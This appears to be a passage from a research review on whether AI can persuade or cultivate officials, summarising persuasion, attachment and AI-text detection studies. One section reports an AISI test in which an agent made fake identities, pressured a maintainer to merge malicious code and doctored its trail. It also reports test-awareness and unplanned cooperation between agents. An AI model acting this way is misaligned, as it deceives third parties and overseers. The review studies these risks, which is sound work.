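The claim that an assistant would also be more persuasive has much less evidence behind it. The staffer was a nonpartisan human who worked for the legislators' own caucus and had to keep working with them. An AI assistant comes from a company, and legislators might see it as a neutral reference tool, a colleague or the product of a business with its own interests. No experiment has compared the same briefing from an assistant, a staffer and an outside correspondent. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, since many offices already use AI.

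Lobbying in person also did poorly, so writing itself does not explain the weak results. The veterans' advocate met legislators face to face and had no detectable effect, and office meetings in California did no better than no contact. The lobbyists did poorly even though they had existing relationships, which should lower our estimate of what an AI would gain by cultivating someone. Being on good terms with a legislator may get an advocate a meeting without persuading the legislator to sign the bill.

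The experiments could still miss a good deal of influence. They mostly counted tweets and cosponsorships, which are public, while a lobbyist might care more about a legislator's private word with a colleague or a change to one clause. Two of the email experiments also left out party leaders, in one case because the lobbyist considered them too important to leave contact with them to chance.

Average effects are also weak evidence about an AI that needs only one official. In an experiment with 210 legislators, winning over one more legislator on a single issue would change support by about half a percentage point, far too little to detect. An AI could write to all 210 and spend the next year on the three who seemed interested. The researchers couldn't do this, because they had to treat everyone in a group alike.

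The largest gap in this research is sustained contact. Camp and colleagues compared legislators who received the college lobbyist's report in two successive years with those who received it once or never, and found no sign that repetition helped. But each group had fewer than a hundred legislators, and only one to three in each supported the bills. Two reports about eight months apart are also a poor test of a correspondence in which each letter builds on the last. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested repeated contact with an AI, but not on officials. Nobody has randomly assigned legislators to months of correspondence with the same person or AI and then checked whether they came to rely on it.

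## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion, trust and attachment

Researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of people to measure how well an AI can change someone's mind in conversation, and whether people come to trust it, rely on it or feel close to it. Most participants were paid volunteers from the general public, and some were students. Researchers did not set out to recruit officials, executives or policy staff for any of the experiments in this section.

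### AI against expert persuaders

The toughest human persuaders compared with AI so far were champion debaters, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten stances on UK policy. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the stance, and rated their agreement again. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

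The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control conversation, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
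| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament had four rounds and started with 1,154 online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the ten stances themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

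In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their conversations had worked, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and Wagner's team also estimated each human persuader's effect separately across the first two experiments, and the best of them was four points below the AI.

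The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and they had to type every word during the conversation. The AI was not compared with anyone like a lobbyist who has known a senator for ten years, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that its lead may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts.

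### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made the AI roughly match the debaters' length and speed. It then tied almost exactly with the coached debaters.

The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in their persuasiveness. Participants' ratings point the same way. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it by about 12 points out of 100, and their sense that it understood them by about 7. Human persuaders who relied mostly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

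So the AI seems to have won by supplying more material, and only partly, if at all, by being more charming. This is plausible but unproven, because the researchers changed length and speed together and did not randomly assign the number of claims. They also can't tell why more claims work better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

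If the explanation is right, a busy official is a poor target. For a minister who reads only the first fifty words of every message, the AI would be something like the slowed-down version, which only matched an elite debater. An AI office assistant is less limited by this, because a politician who asks it for a full briefing on a bill wants the detail.

Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. In the threat model, a decision maker gradually stops checking what the AI writes, but many of these participants may never have checked at all. An official with staff and a reputation to protect has more reason to check than they did.

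### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments that compared ways of making AI persuasive. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The table gives the approximate gain in persuasion from each method.

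| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The experiment in the second row tested Burtell and Woodside's prediction that an AI would have an advantage because it can draft many replies and send the best. The researchers trained a second model to predict which draft would change the participant's mind most, and had it choose from at least 12 at every turn. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A lobbying firm or a foreign state could therefore build a persuasive AI without access to the best models. Models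 that large companies had already trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points on average.

Tailoring messages to the participant helped surprisingly little, adding at most one point under any method. The models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received nine facts such as age and party. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results weaken the idea that an AI would win over officials by studying their personalities, at least in a single conversation. But the models in these experiments had only a few survey answers to work with, much less than an assistant would learn by reading a politician's drafts for a year.

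Persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a side effect of producing so many claims. David Rand, who worked on the experiments, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than truth.

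Errors matter more in a long relationship than in a conversation between strangers. An official who acts on a false figure and is embarrassed may stop replying. To keep its contacts, an AI would have to make fewer claims or check them more carefully, and making fewer claims would reduce the advantage it had over the debaters.

Rand also worked on experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, which Science News describes in the same article. In three countries, including the US before its 2024 presidential election, brief chats with an AI moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This suggests that knowing an AI's aim may not protect officials from its influence.

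### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. A month after participants in the 2025 experiments talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the experiments with debaters rated the policy stances again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants who had talked about Save the Children got another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

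If an AI spoke to a legislator the evening before a vote, most of its persuasive effect would remain the next morning, but nearly all of it would fade between a conversation in January and a decision in October. Cultivating a relationship is supposed to solve this problem through repeated contact. These experiments can't show whether repetition works because none of them tested a planned series of conversations on the same issue.

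### A familiar assistant with a hidden aim

One field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion by an AI that people already knew. Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening and at most once per session. The other two groups kept a normal assistant for those eight weeks, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

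Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was growing over time.

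The assistant rarely had a chance to persuade users about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden persuasion group had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60%. Limited exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. Even if the whole effect came from that 60%, it would be less than 0.06 standard deviations per user, so a couple of passing remarks over two months seem to do very little.

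How much this should reassure a minister depends on what the minister uses an assistant for. Members of the public seldom ask about basic income, but someone who drafts housing policy will ask an assistant about housing every day. A smaller test within the same project was closer to the minister's situation. During the familiarisation period, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. It gave half of them a favourable view, without telling them it was taking a side, and gave the rest a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the hidden remarks.

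### Closeness to a partner with an AI label

Besides persuasion, psychologists have measured how close people feel to an AI. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a standard exercise in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The 492 participants were students at German universities. Each believed that a partner was answering live, but either real students or an AI had written the partner's answers beforehand. Afterwards, participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

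When the questions were personal and participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.5 out of 9) than to the real students (3.9). In small talk they felt closer to the students, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's answers contained more words about itself, its feelings and other people than the students' answers did, and participants felt closer to partners who wrote this way.

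However, the AI had no feelings or friends to write about. The researchers had told it to answer as six invented students, so its personal disclosures were made up. An AI posing as a human could do the same with an official, but one that admitted to being an AI would give the official a reason to distrust it if it claimed a treasured childhood memory.

Kleinert and colleagues found that telling participants their partner was an AI lowered closeness from about 4.2 to 3.7, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. These participants also wrote about 8% less. Even so, closeness rose by about one point over a conversation with an AI that was correctly labelled as one. The test of whether the label removes the AI's advantage over humans was inconclusive. The researchers also planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could send money to their partner, but they dropped the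 measure because 47% sent the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not reduce its effect on opinions. This is consistent with the finding that AI persuades mainly through facts, since people can still find a fact useful when it comes from an AI. However, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. An official may therefore be put off more by a suspected agenda than by knowing that advice comes from an AI.

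### A week of messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, came closer to real cultivation. They studied fraud in which a scammer befriends someone by text for weeks before asking for money. They told 22 people, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two partners over WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

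Participants trusted the AI more than the human and felt a stronger connection to it. They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful. At the end, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended.

This experiment is unusually relevant because it is the only one here in which a partner first built a relationship and then used it to get something. It is also very small, and the percentages correspond to about ten people and about four. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may just have preferred the tool. Unlike emotional trust, trust in the AI's reliability was not clearly higher, and reliability is probably what an official wants most from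 an adviser.

Participants had also promised to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment skipped the stage when most people would ignore a stranger. Despite that promise and a small payment, 10 of the 32 enrolled participants dropped out, mainly for lack of time or interest. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the remaining 22 correctly identified it. This may be hindsight, as Gressel and colleagues suggest, but it also means that one warning from a colleague could be enough to expose an AI that has kept up a false identity for a week.

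### A month of daily conversation

The most careful test of attachment lasted four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers controlled how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship by changing its internal workings directly. They first found a pattern of activity in the model, a vector v, that corresponds to warm and personal behaviour such as humour, displays of emotion and interest in the user. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of that pattern to its normal activity, h:

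h′ = h + λv

At λ = 1 the model was very warm, at λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. This method gives finer control than written instructions, and participants can't easily override it through conversation. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed personal problems or UK policy, and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations.

Warm versions of the AI increased several signs of attachment compared with cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, people felt more understood (by 10 points) and sadder when conversations ended (by 6). They also relied on the AI slightly more (by 3), which included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Attachment was strongest at a warmth setting of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3, so a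 little more warmth would bring it close to the level that produced the most attachment.

However, the warm AI's lead over the cold one in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the month went on, while their sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they found in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more will develop this pattern.

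Several results count against the idea that warmth gives an AI leverage over officials. People did not find the warm AI more helpful. Four weeks with it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health, so they got no lasting benefit that might make them feel indebted to it. Warmth had a small effect on reliance, and the subject of the conversation mattered more. People who discussed personal problems relied on the AI almost 9 points more than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month. An AI that writes to an official about export rules would therefore encourage more reliance if it could get the official to talk about a personal problem, such as a divorce.

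Memory also had little effect on attachment. Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered them, but this didn't change how engaging or likeable they found it, and only slightly increased their sense that it was a friend. A long memory may still be useful to an AI broker in other ways.

A second month-long trial measured dependence on an ordinary commercial chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After a week, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

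Text users became slightly more dependent than voice users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, which suggests that communicating in writing does not greatly limit an AI's ability to foster dependence. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence after personal conversations than after freely chosen ones, while Kirk's team found more reliance after personal conversations than after political ones. These findings may not conflict, because the two trials compared different topics and measured different things. People could easily need an AI emotionally without acting on its advice, or the reverse, and acting on advice matters more for influence over decisions.

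### How evaluators measure influence

Several of these experiments involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen explained that the institute defines influence to include changes in what people feel, as well as in what they believe or do. Three abilities contribute to influence: deception (deliberately misinforming someone), persuasion (openly convincing them), and relationship-seeking (encouraging them to treat the AI as a social partner). An AI can combine these, for example by using what it learned about someone as a friend to choose a better argument.

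Gausen listed five ways to measure these abilities, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Check whether a model refuses requests to influence people.
2. Let it talk to a simulated user over many turns.
3. Have experts try to make it misbehave.
4. Study records of real use.
5. Run randomised experiments on people.

The first two methods are the most common because developers can repeat them for every new model. But they mostly measure what the model writes, and the same argument can convince one reader and annoy another, so the institute regards randomised experiments as the best method.

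At the time of the talk, the institute's experiments had involved nearly 100,000 people. About 16,000 of them had played games in which they had an incentive to keep information from their partner if it was an AI, and Gausen called the AI systems superhuman at extracting the secrets. This may matter as much to the threat as the persuasion results, because an AI that is good at drawing out private information could become a useful broker without changing anyone's mind. However, secrets are easier to extract in a game, where players risk only a small reward, than from an official who may lose a job.

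The institute's more recent results are the win over the debaters and the follow-up in which most of that effect had disappeared. None of its experiments described here measures leverage. Measuring it would require building a relationship with someone and then checking whether they agree to one request after another. Gressel's team made a single request of 22 people.

### From paid volunteers to officials

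Every participant had agreed to take part. People in the debate experiments were paid to spend 14 minutes reading arguments about policy, whereas a minister can delete the message. The 2025 experiments had the same limitation, and Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to hold such conversations voluntarily a "critical bottleneck". The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about the first two steps of the threat, reaching a decision maker and getting a reply.

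Officials also know more about their subjects than the average volunteer. In the debate experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones. The difference is modest, and the AI outperformed humans in nearly every subgroup the researchers examined. But a member of the public who scores well on a survey about a policy still knows much less about it than the civil servant who wrote it.

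No one argued the other side, either. A legislator who hears a strong case for a bill from an AI will probably also hear the case against it from colleagues, lobbyists or another AI. Two persuaders of similar skill might largely offset each other, unless an office assistant filters out one of them.

Changing people's opinions may not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI made people more likely to sign petitions. But Hackenburg and Wagner's team report that the fact-heavy conversations that work best on opinions were less effective at getting people to act. The team used a different approach when asking for donations. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus also requires little effort or money.

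The experiments could underestimate the danger in other ways. They gave the AI minutes or weeks, while a real campaign could take years. Like the experiments on legislators, they did not let the persuader concentrate on the few people who responded best. Most also used models older than today's best, though the 2025 results suggest that larger models bring fairly small gains in persuasion.

The biggest puzzle is why AI persuaded people most effectively with facts in these experiments, when lobbyists who gave legislators research had no detectable effect. The difference between a conversation and a document can explain at most part of this, because GPT-4o's conversations were 41% more persuasive than its 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved paid readers by about 7 points. Another possible explanation is that the legislators who read the lobbyists' material were deciding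 whether to support a bill publicly, where colleagues, donors and voters could hold them to it, while participants in the experiments only moved a slider and didn't have to explain their answer to anyone.

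## AI agents that write to influential people and assistants that advise them

AI agents have started emailing strangers, and several recipients have described the experience. Unlike the paid volunteers in the persuasion experiments, these recipients did not have to read anything, so their accounts are some evidence about the first two steps of the threat, reaching someone and getting a reply. But the accounts are anecdotes, and none of these recipients held public office.

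### An email to a philosopher

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge philosopher who works on AI and the mind, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, the sender asked about a paper Shevlin had just published on whether AI models can tell if they are conscious. In the second paragraph, the sender said it was Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, running as an autonomous agent with a memory that lasted between sessions. It added that the paper dealt with questions it actually faced.

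Alexander Yue, a student of physics and computer science at Stanford University, had written the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it a memory, web access and a limited amount of credit to run on, and told it to decide what it wanted to do and who it would become. According to Yue, the agent worked out that it had only a few sessions and needed to use each one well. It turned to philosophy papers, found Shevlin's, and emailed him and two researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

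Shevlin wrote back, but the two researchers did not. The agent couldn't read Shevlin's reply, perhaps because of an error, so the exchange ended there. Yue came forward as the agent's builder most of a month later. Shevlin had also posted about the email on social media, and other AI agents that saw the post soon wrote to him with follow-up questions.

One reply to three emails is far too little to estimate a reply rate. The fault that ended the exchange would also be easy to fix, so it is weak evidence of what a similar agent could do next time. The choice of recipients suggests that an agent can end up writing to people who help shape AI without planning to. Yue never asked the agent to seek influence, yet two of the three people it wrote to worked at leading AI companies. The reason is most likely harmless, since the agent was reading about AI and consciousness, and some of the people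 who work on that subject are employed by AI companies. Shevlin explains the email's subject in a similar way, saying that models talk about consciousness because they learned from people, who talk about it too.

### A campaign, a sales pitch and two reports

A journalist who covers internet oddities exchanged emails for several weeks with an agent that said it was running for president of the United States. The New World's *The AI candidate running for the White House* traces this campaign, Claude2028, to a joke. Jenny Nicholson, a former advertising creative who now works in AI, had told Claude she might get a "Claude for President" sticker. Within an hour, Claude had drafted campaign principles and built a website without her involvement. It then answered its own email and looked for writers to contact, including the journalist.

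The journalist learned from the agent's messages that it had recruited about 40 people to an online chat group. It had also taken positions on abortion and gun control because people asked for them. Someone created a cryptocurrency to celebrate the campaign, and one person lost $7,000 on it.

Forty people in a chat group is a small achievement, and many of them may have joined for fun, since an AI cannot legally become president. But an agent that openly said it was an AI did bring people together around a project, as a broker does when connecting contacts. The project's values came from the agent's principal, Nicholson, who gives each new AI instructions that reflect her own broadly liberal principles. The journalist recognised those principles in the campaign's platform. After the journalist interviewed Nicholson, the agent emailed to say that it had read the transcript and disagreed with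 one of her remarks. So when someone checks up on an agent by contacting the human behind it, the agent may see the conversation.

In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Julien Danjou, the founder of the software company Mergify, describes a more ordinary approach. He received a sales email from a sender named Elif, who had read his posts about how programmers review code and was offering a tool that scores proposed code changes. Danjou asked how many customers the tool had. Elif answered that there were none, and that it was an AI agent whose operator, a researcher in Arizona, had given it a small budget to build something useful. Danjou kept talking, found the exchange more useful than most sales emails from people, and told Elif to write again in a few weeks.

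This case is closest to the threat because a company decision maker invited an AI to stay in touch. Elif revealed that it was an AI only after Danjou had replied, so he still thought it was a person when it got past the hardest early step. Its admission that it had no customers seems to have helped. Danjou notes that this honesty might itself be a sales technique, and that Elif might have sent 500 personalised pitches that day. The conversation did not lead to a sale.

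In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails that AI agents had sent him. He called them "vaguely coherent" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One came from an agent named Tenner, which had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Tenner listed what had kept it from opening accounts on various websites and did not ask Schneier for anything. The other agent had examined the signup forms of 257 online communities and found that eight contained instructions meant to catch AI systems. It suggested that this finding might be worth linking to.

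Schneier's post does not mention a reply to either agent, but publishing the emails gave them a larger audience than a private reply would have. A commenter suspected that people sometimes pretend to be autonomous AI agents. Schneier agreed this was possible but thought both emails read like AI writing.

Tenner reported in its email that mail servers had accepted six of its seven outgoing messages, although an accepted message can still land in a spam folder. The other agent wrote that most providers would not accept mail from its own server, so it had to send the email through another service. Tenner also complained that websites block agents whether or not they identify themselves as agents. If that is generally true, honest agents gain nothing from disclosure, and the people who run them have a reason to stop it.

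| Recipient | Who set the goal | When the agent said it was an AI | Length of the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Shevlin | Yue told the agent to choose its own | Second paragraph | One message each way | A reply it could not read, and publicity |
| Journalist at The New World | The agent, after Nicholson's joke and with her values | At the start | A few messages over several weeks | An article |
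| Julien Danjou | An operator who wanted a useful product | After Danjou had replied | At least two emails from the agent | An invitation to write again |
| Bruce Schneier (from Tenner) | An operator who set a money target | First sentence | One email | Publication on a widely read blog |
| Bruce Schneier (from the other agent) | Unknown | Last paragraph | One email | Publication on the same blog |

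Each email matched something the recipient had written or was known for. In persuasion experiments, tailoring an argument to a person added little to its effect, but tailoring may matter more for getting a busy stranger to reply. Danjou and Shevlin both singled out how closely the emails engaged with their work.

The sender being an AI did not put these people off, and it was probably part of why Shevlin and the journalist replied. This advantage will fade as such emails become common, because a civil servant who has already received many will have little reason to be charmed by another. Shevlin expects that everybody will soon receive sustained, highly personalised emails from AI agents, and says he might need an agent of his own to filter them.

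### Agents that wait for instructions

These agents took an unusual amount of initiative. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memories and almost unrestricted control of their own computers, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. By default, the software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed its attention. An agent could have used these checks to pursue a project of its own, for example by leaving itself a list of next steps.

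The agents almost never started projects unprompted. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and one did this even though its owner had told it to act autonomously. The scheduling software often failed, which may explain part of the result, but Shapira and colleagues still did not see agents start projects on their own after an update fixed some of the faults.

Yue's agent wrote to strangers in the same month, so the difference was probably due more to its instructions and setup than to a general tendency of AI agents at the time. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study used models from early 2026 and an operator who wants an agent to contact officials can tell it to.

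### AI-written public comments

Campaigns can now also use AI to write to officials in bulk, without building relationships with them, when US agencies ask the public to comment on proposed rules and projects. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent energy projects and environmental rules have attracted large numbers of comments, many of them written with automation tools and AI. Critics worry that the comments misrepresent public opinion, and some agencies are considering systems to screen them out.

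A campaign that floods an agency with AI-written comments tries to make an opinion look common. It doesn't need a reply, and it gains nothing if an official remembers one of the names. An AI agent trying to build a relationship with an official has to be memorable, and it would do badly if the official noticed hundreds of similar messages. Evidence of such floods therefore doesn't show that anyone is cultivating agency staff.

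### A test in which an agent deceived a real person

The agents that emailed Shevlin and Schneier disclosed that they were AI. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an agent that had concealed this. AISI had given several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

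In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had no part in the exercise. Nine of these runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

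Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI thinks the agent did so because it kept looking for a way to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to finish legitimately, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI (2026) rebuilt the situation as a simulation and, in October, treated the behaviour as partly a failure of alignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

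Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was published the same day and agrees that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training might explain the improvement, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested.

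The agent pressured a stranger for a few days at most, which falls far short of cultivating a relationship, and it worked under conditions that ordinary users do not have. Still, the incident changes one part of the threat model. The agent adopted false identities because they helped with a task unrelated to influencing people, and it had no human principal with something to hide. An AI that poses as a human had seemed most useful to such a principal. An agent with a difficult goal that depends on an official's approval might also adopt false identities.

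The maintainer was also in a position a little like an official's, deciding what enters a project that other people rely on. The agent surrounded the maintainer with invented supporters, much as the AI in Rushing's story sends a politician messages from constituents who do not exist. The attempt failed because a person was suspicious, and AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

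Separate copies of an agent may sometimes pool their resources even when their operator assumes they are independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them, although AISI had not designed the agents to share anything.

### Cases that nobody reports

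People usually write about an AI correspondent because they know it is an AI and find it strange. If an agent passed for a human policy analyst and sent an official dull but useful notes for a year, the official would have no reason to report it. People who delete emails from AI agents rarely write about them either, so agents probably get responses less often than the published cases suggest.

The people in these cases are also unrepresentative. They write about AI, software or the internet, which made them easy for an agent to find and more likely to take an interest and publish the result. A junior official at a trade ministry is less likely to attract such an agent and may not be free to publish anything. If some of the supposed agents are people posing as AI, the cases exaggerate what AI does by itself. We know that AI agents write to strangers and sometimes get an answer, but we can't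 tell from these cases how many do so secretly or how successful those are.

Reading the mail more carefully would not solve this. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite several studies in which people could tell AI text from human text only 50% to 55% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Software can do better if it has plenty of older writing of the same kind to compare with. Parliaments publish archives of their texts, but nobody outside an office has such an archive of its private email, so we know more about politicians' use of AI than about AI agents that write to them.

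### AI text in two parliaments

Suvanto and colleagues studied motions from members of Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, and written statements that UK ministers use to inform Parliament about government business. They took 1,400 texts in each language from before ChatGPT's release, had a language model summarise each one, and then had a model write a new text from the summary. This imitates a politician who types in a few main points and asks for a draft.

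They used the human and AI versions to train a simple classifier. It looks at single words and pairs of words, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of those that occur in a text:

s = α + Σ_i w_i f_i

Here f_i is the value of feature i in the text, such as how often a word occurs, w_i is its weight and α is a constant. If s is zero or more, the classifier labels the text as AI-generated. The weight of a word starts at (c_1 − c_0) / (c_1 + c_0), where c_1 and c_0 are its counts in the AI and human texts. A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human texts starts with a weight of 0.5, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors. A few words typical of AI text are rarely enough to get a text labelled as AI-generated, so the classifier is unlikely to mislabel a politician's writing just because the politician likes one of them.

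On new paragraphs, the classifier was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged about 6% of the human-written paragraphs in English and 4% in Swedish. For the recent parliamentary texts, the researchers therefore ignored paragraphs whose score was close to zero. They counted texts both by classifying each one as a whole and by looking for at least one AI-written paragraph.

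| Year (for Sweden, the session that began that autumn) | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, at least one paragraph | UK, whole text | UK, at least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 6.5% | 9.4% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| 2026 (UK to April) | – | – | 2.1% | 15.5% |

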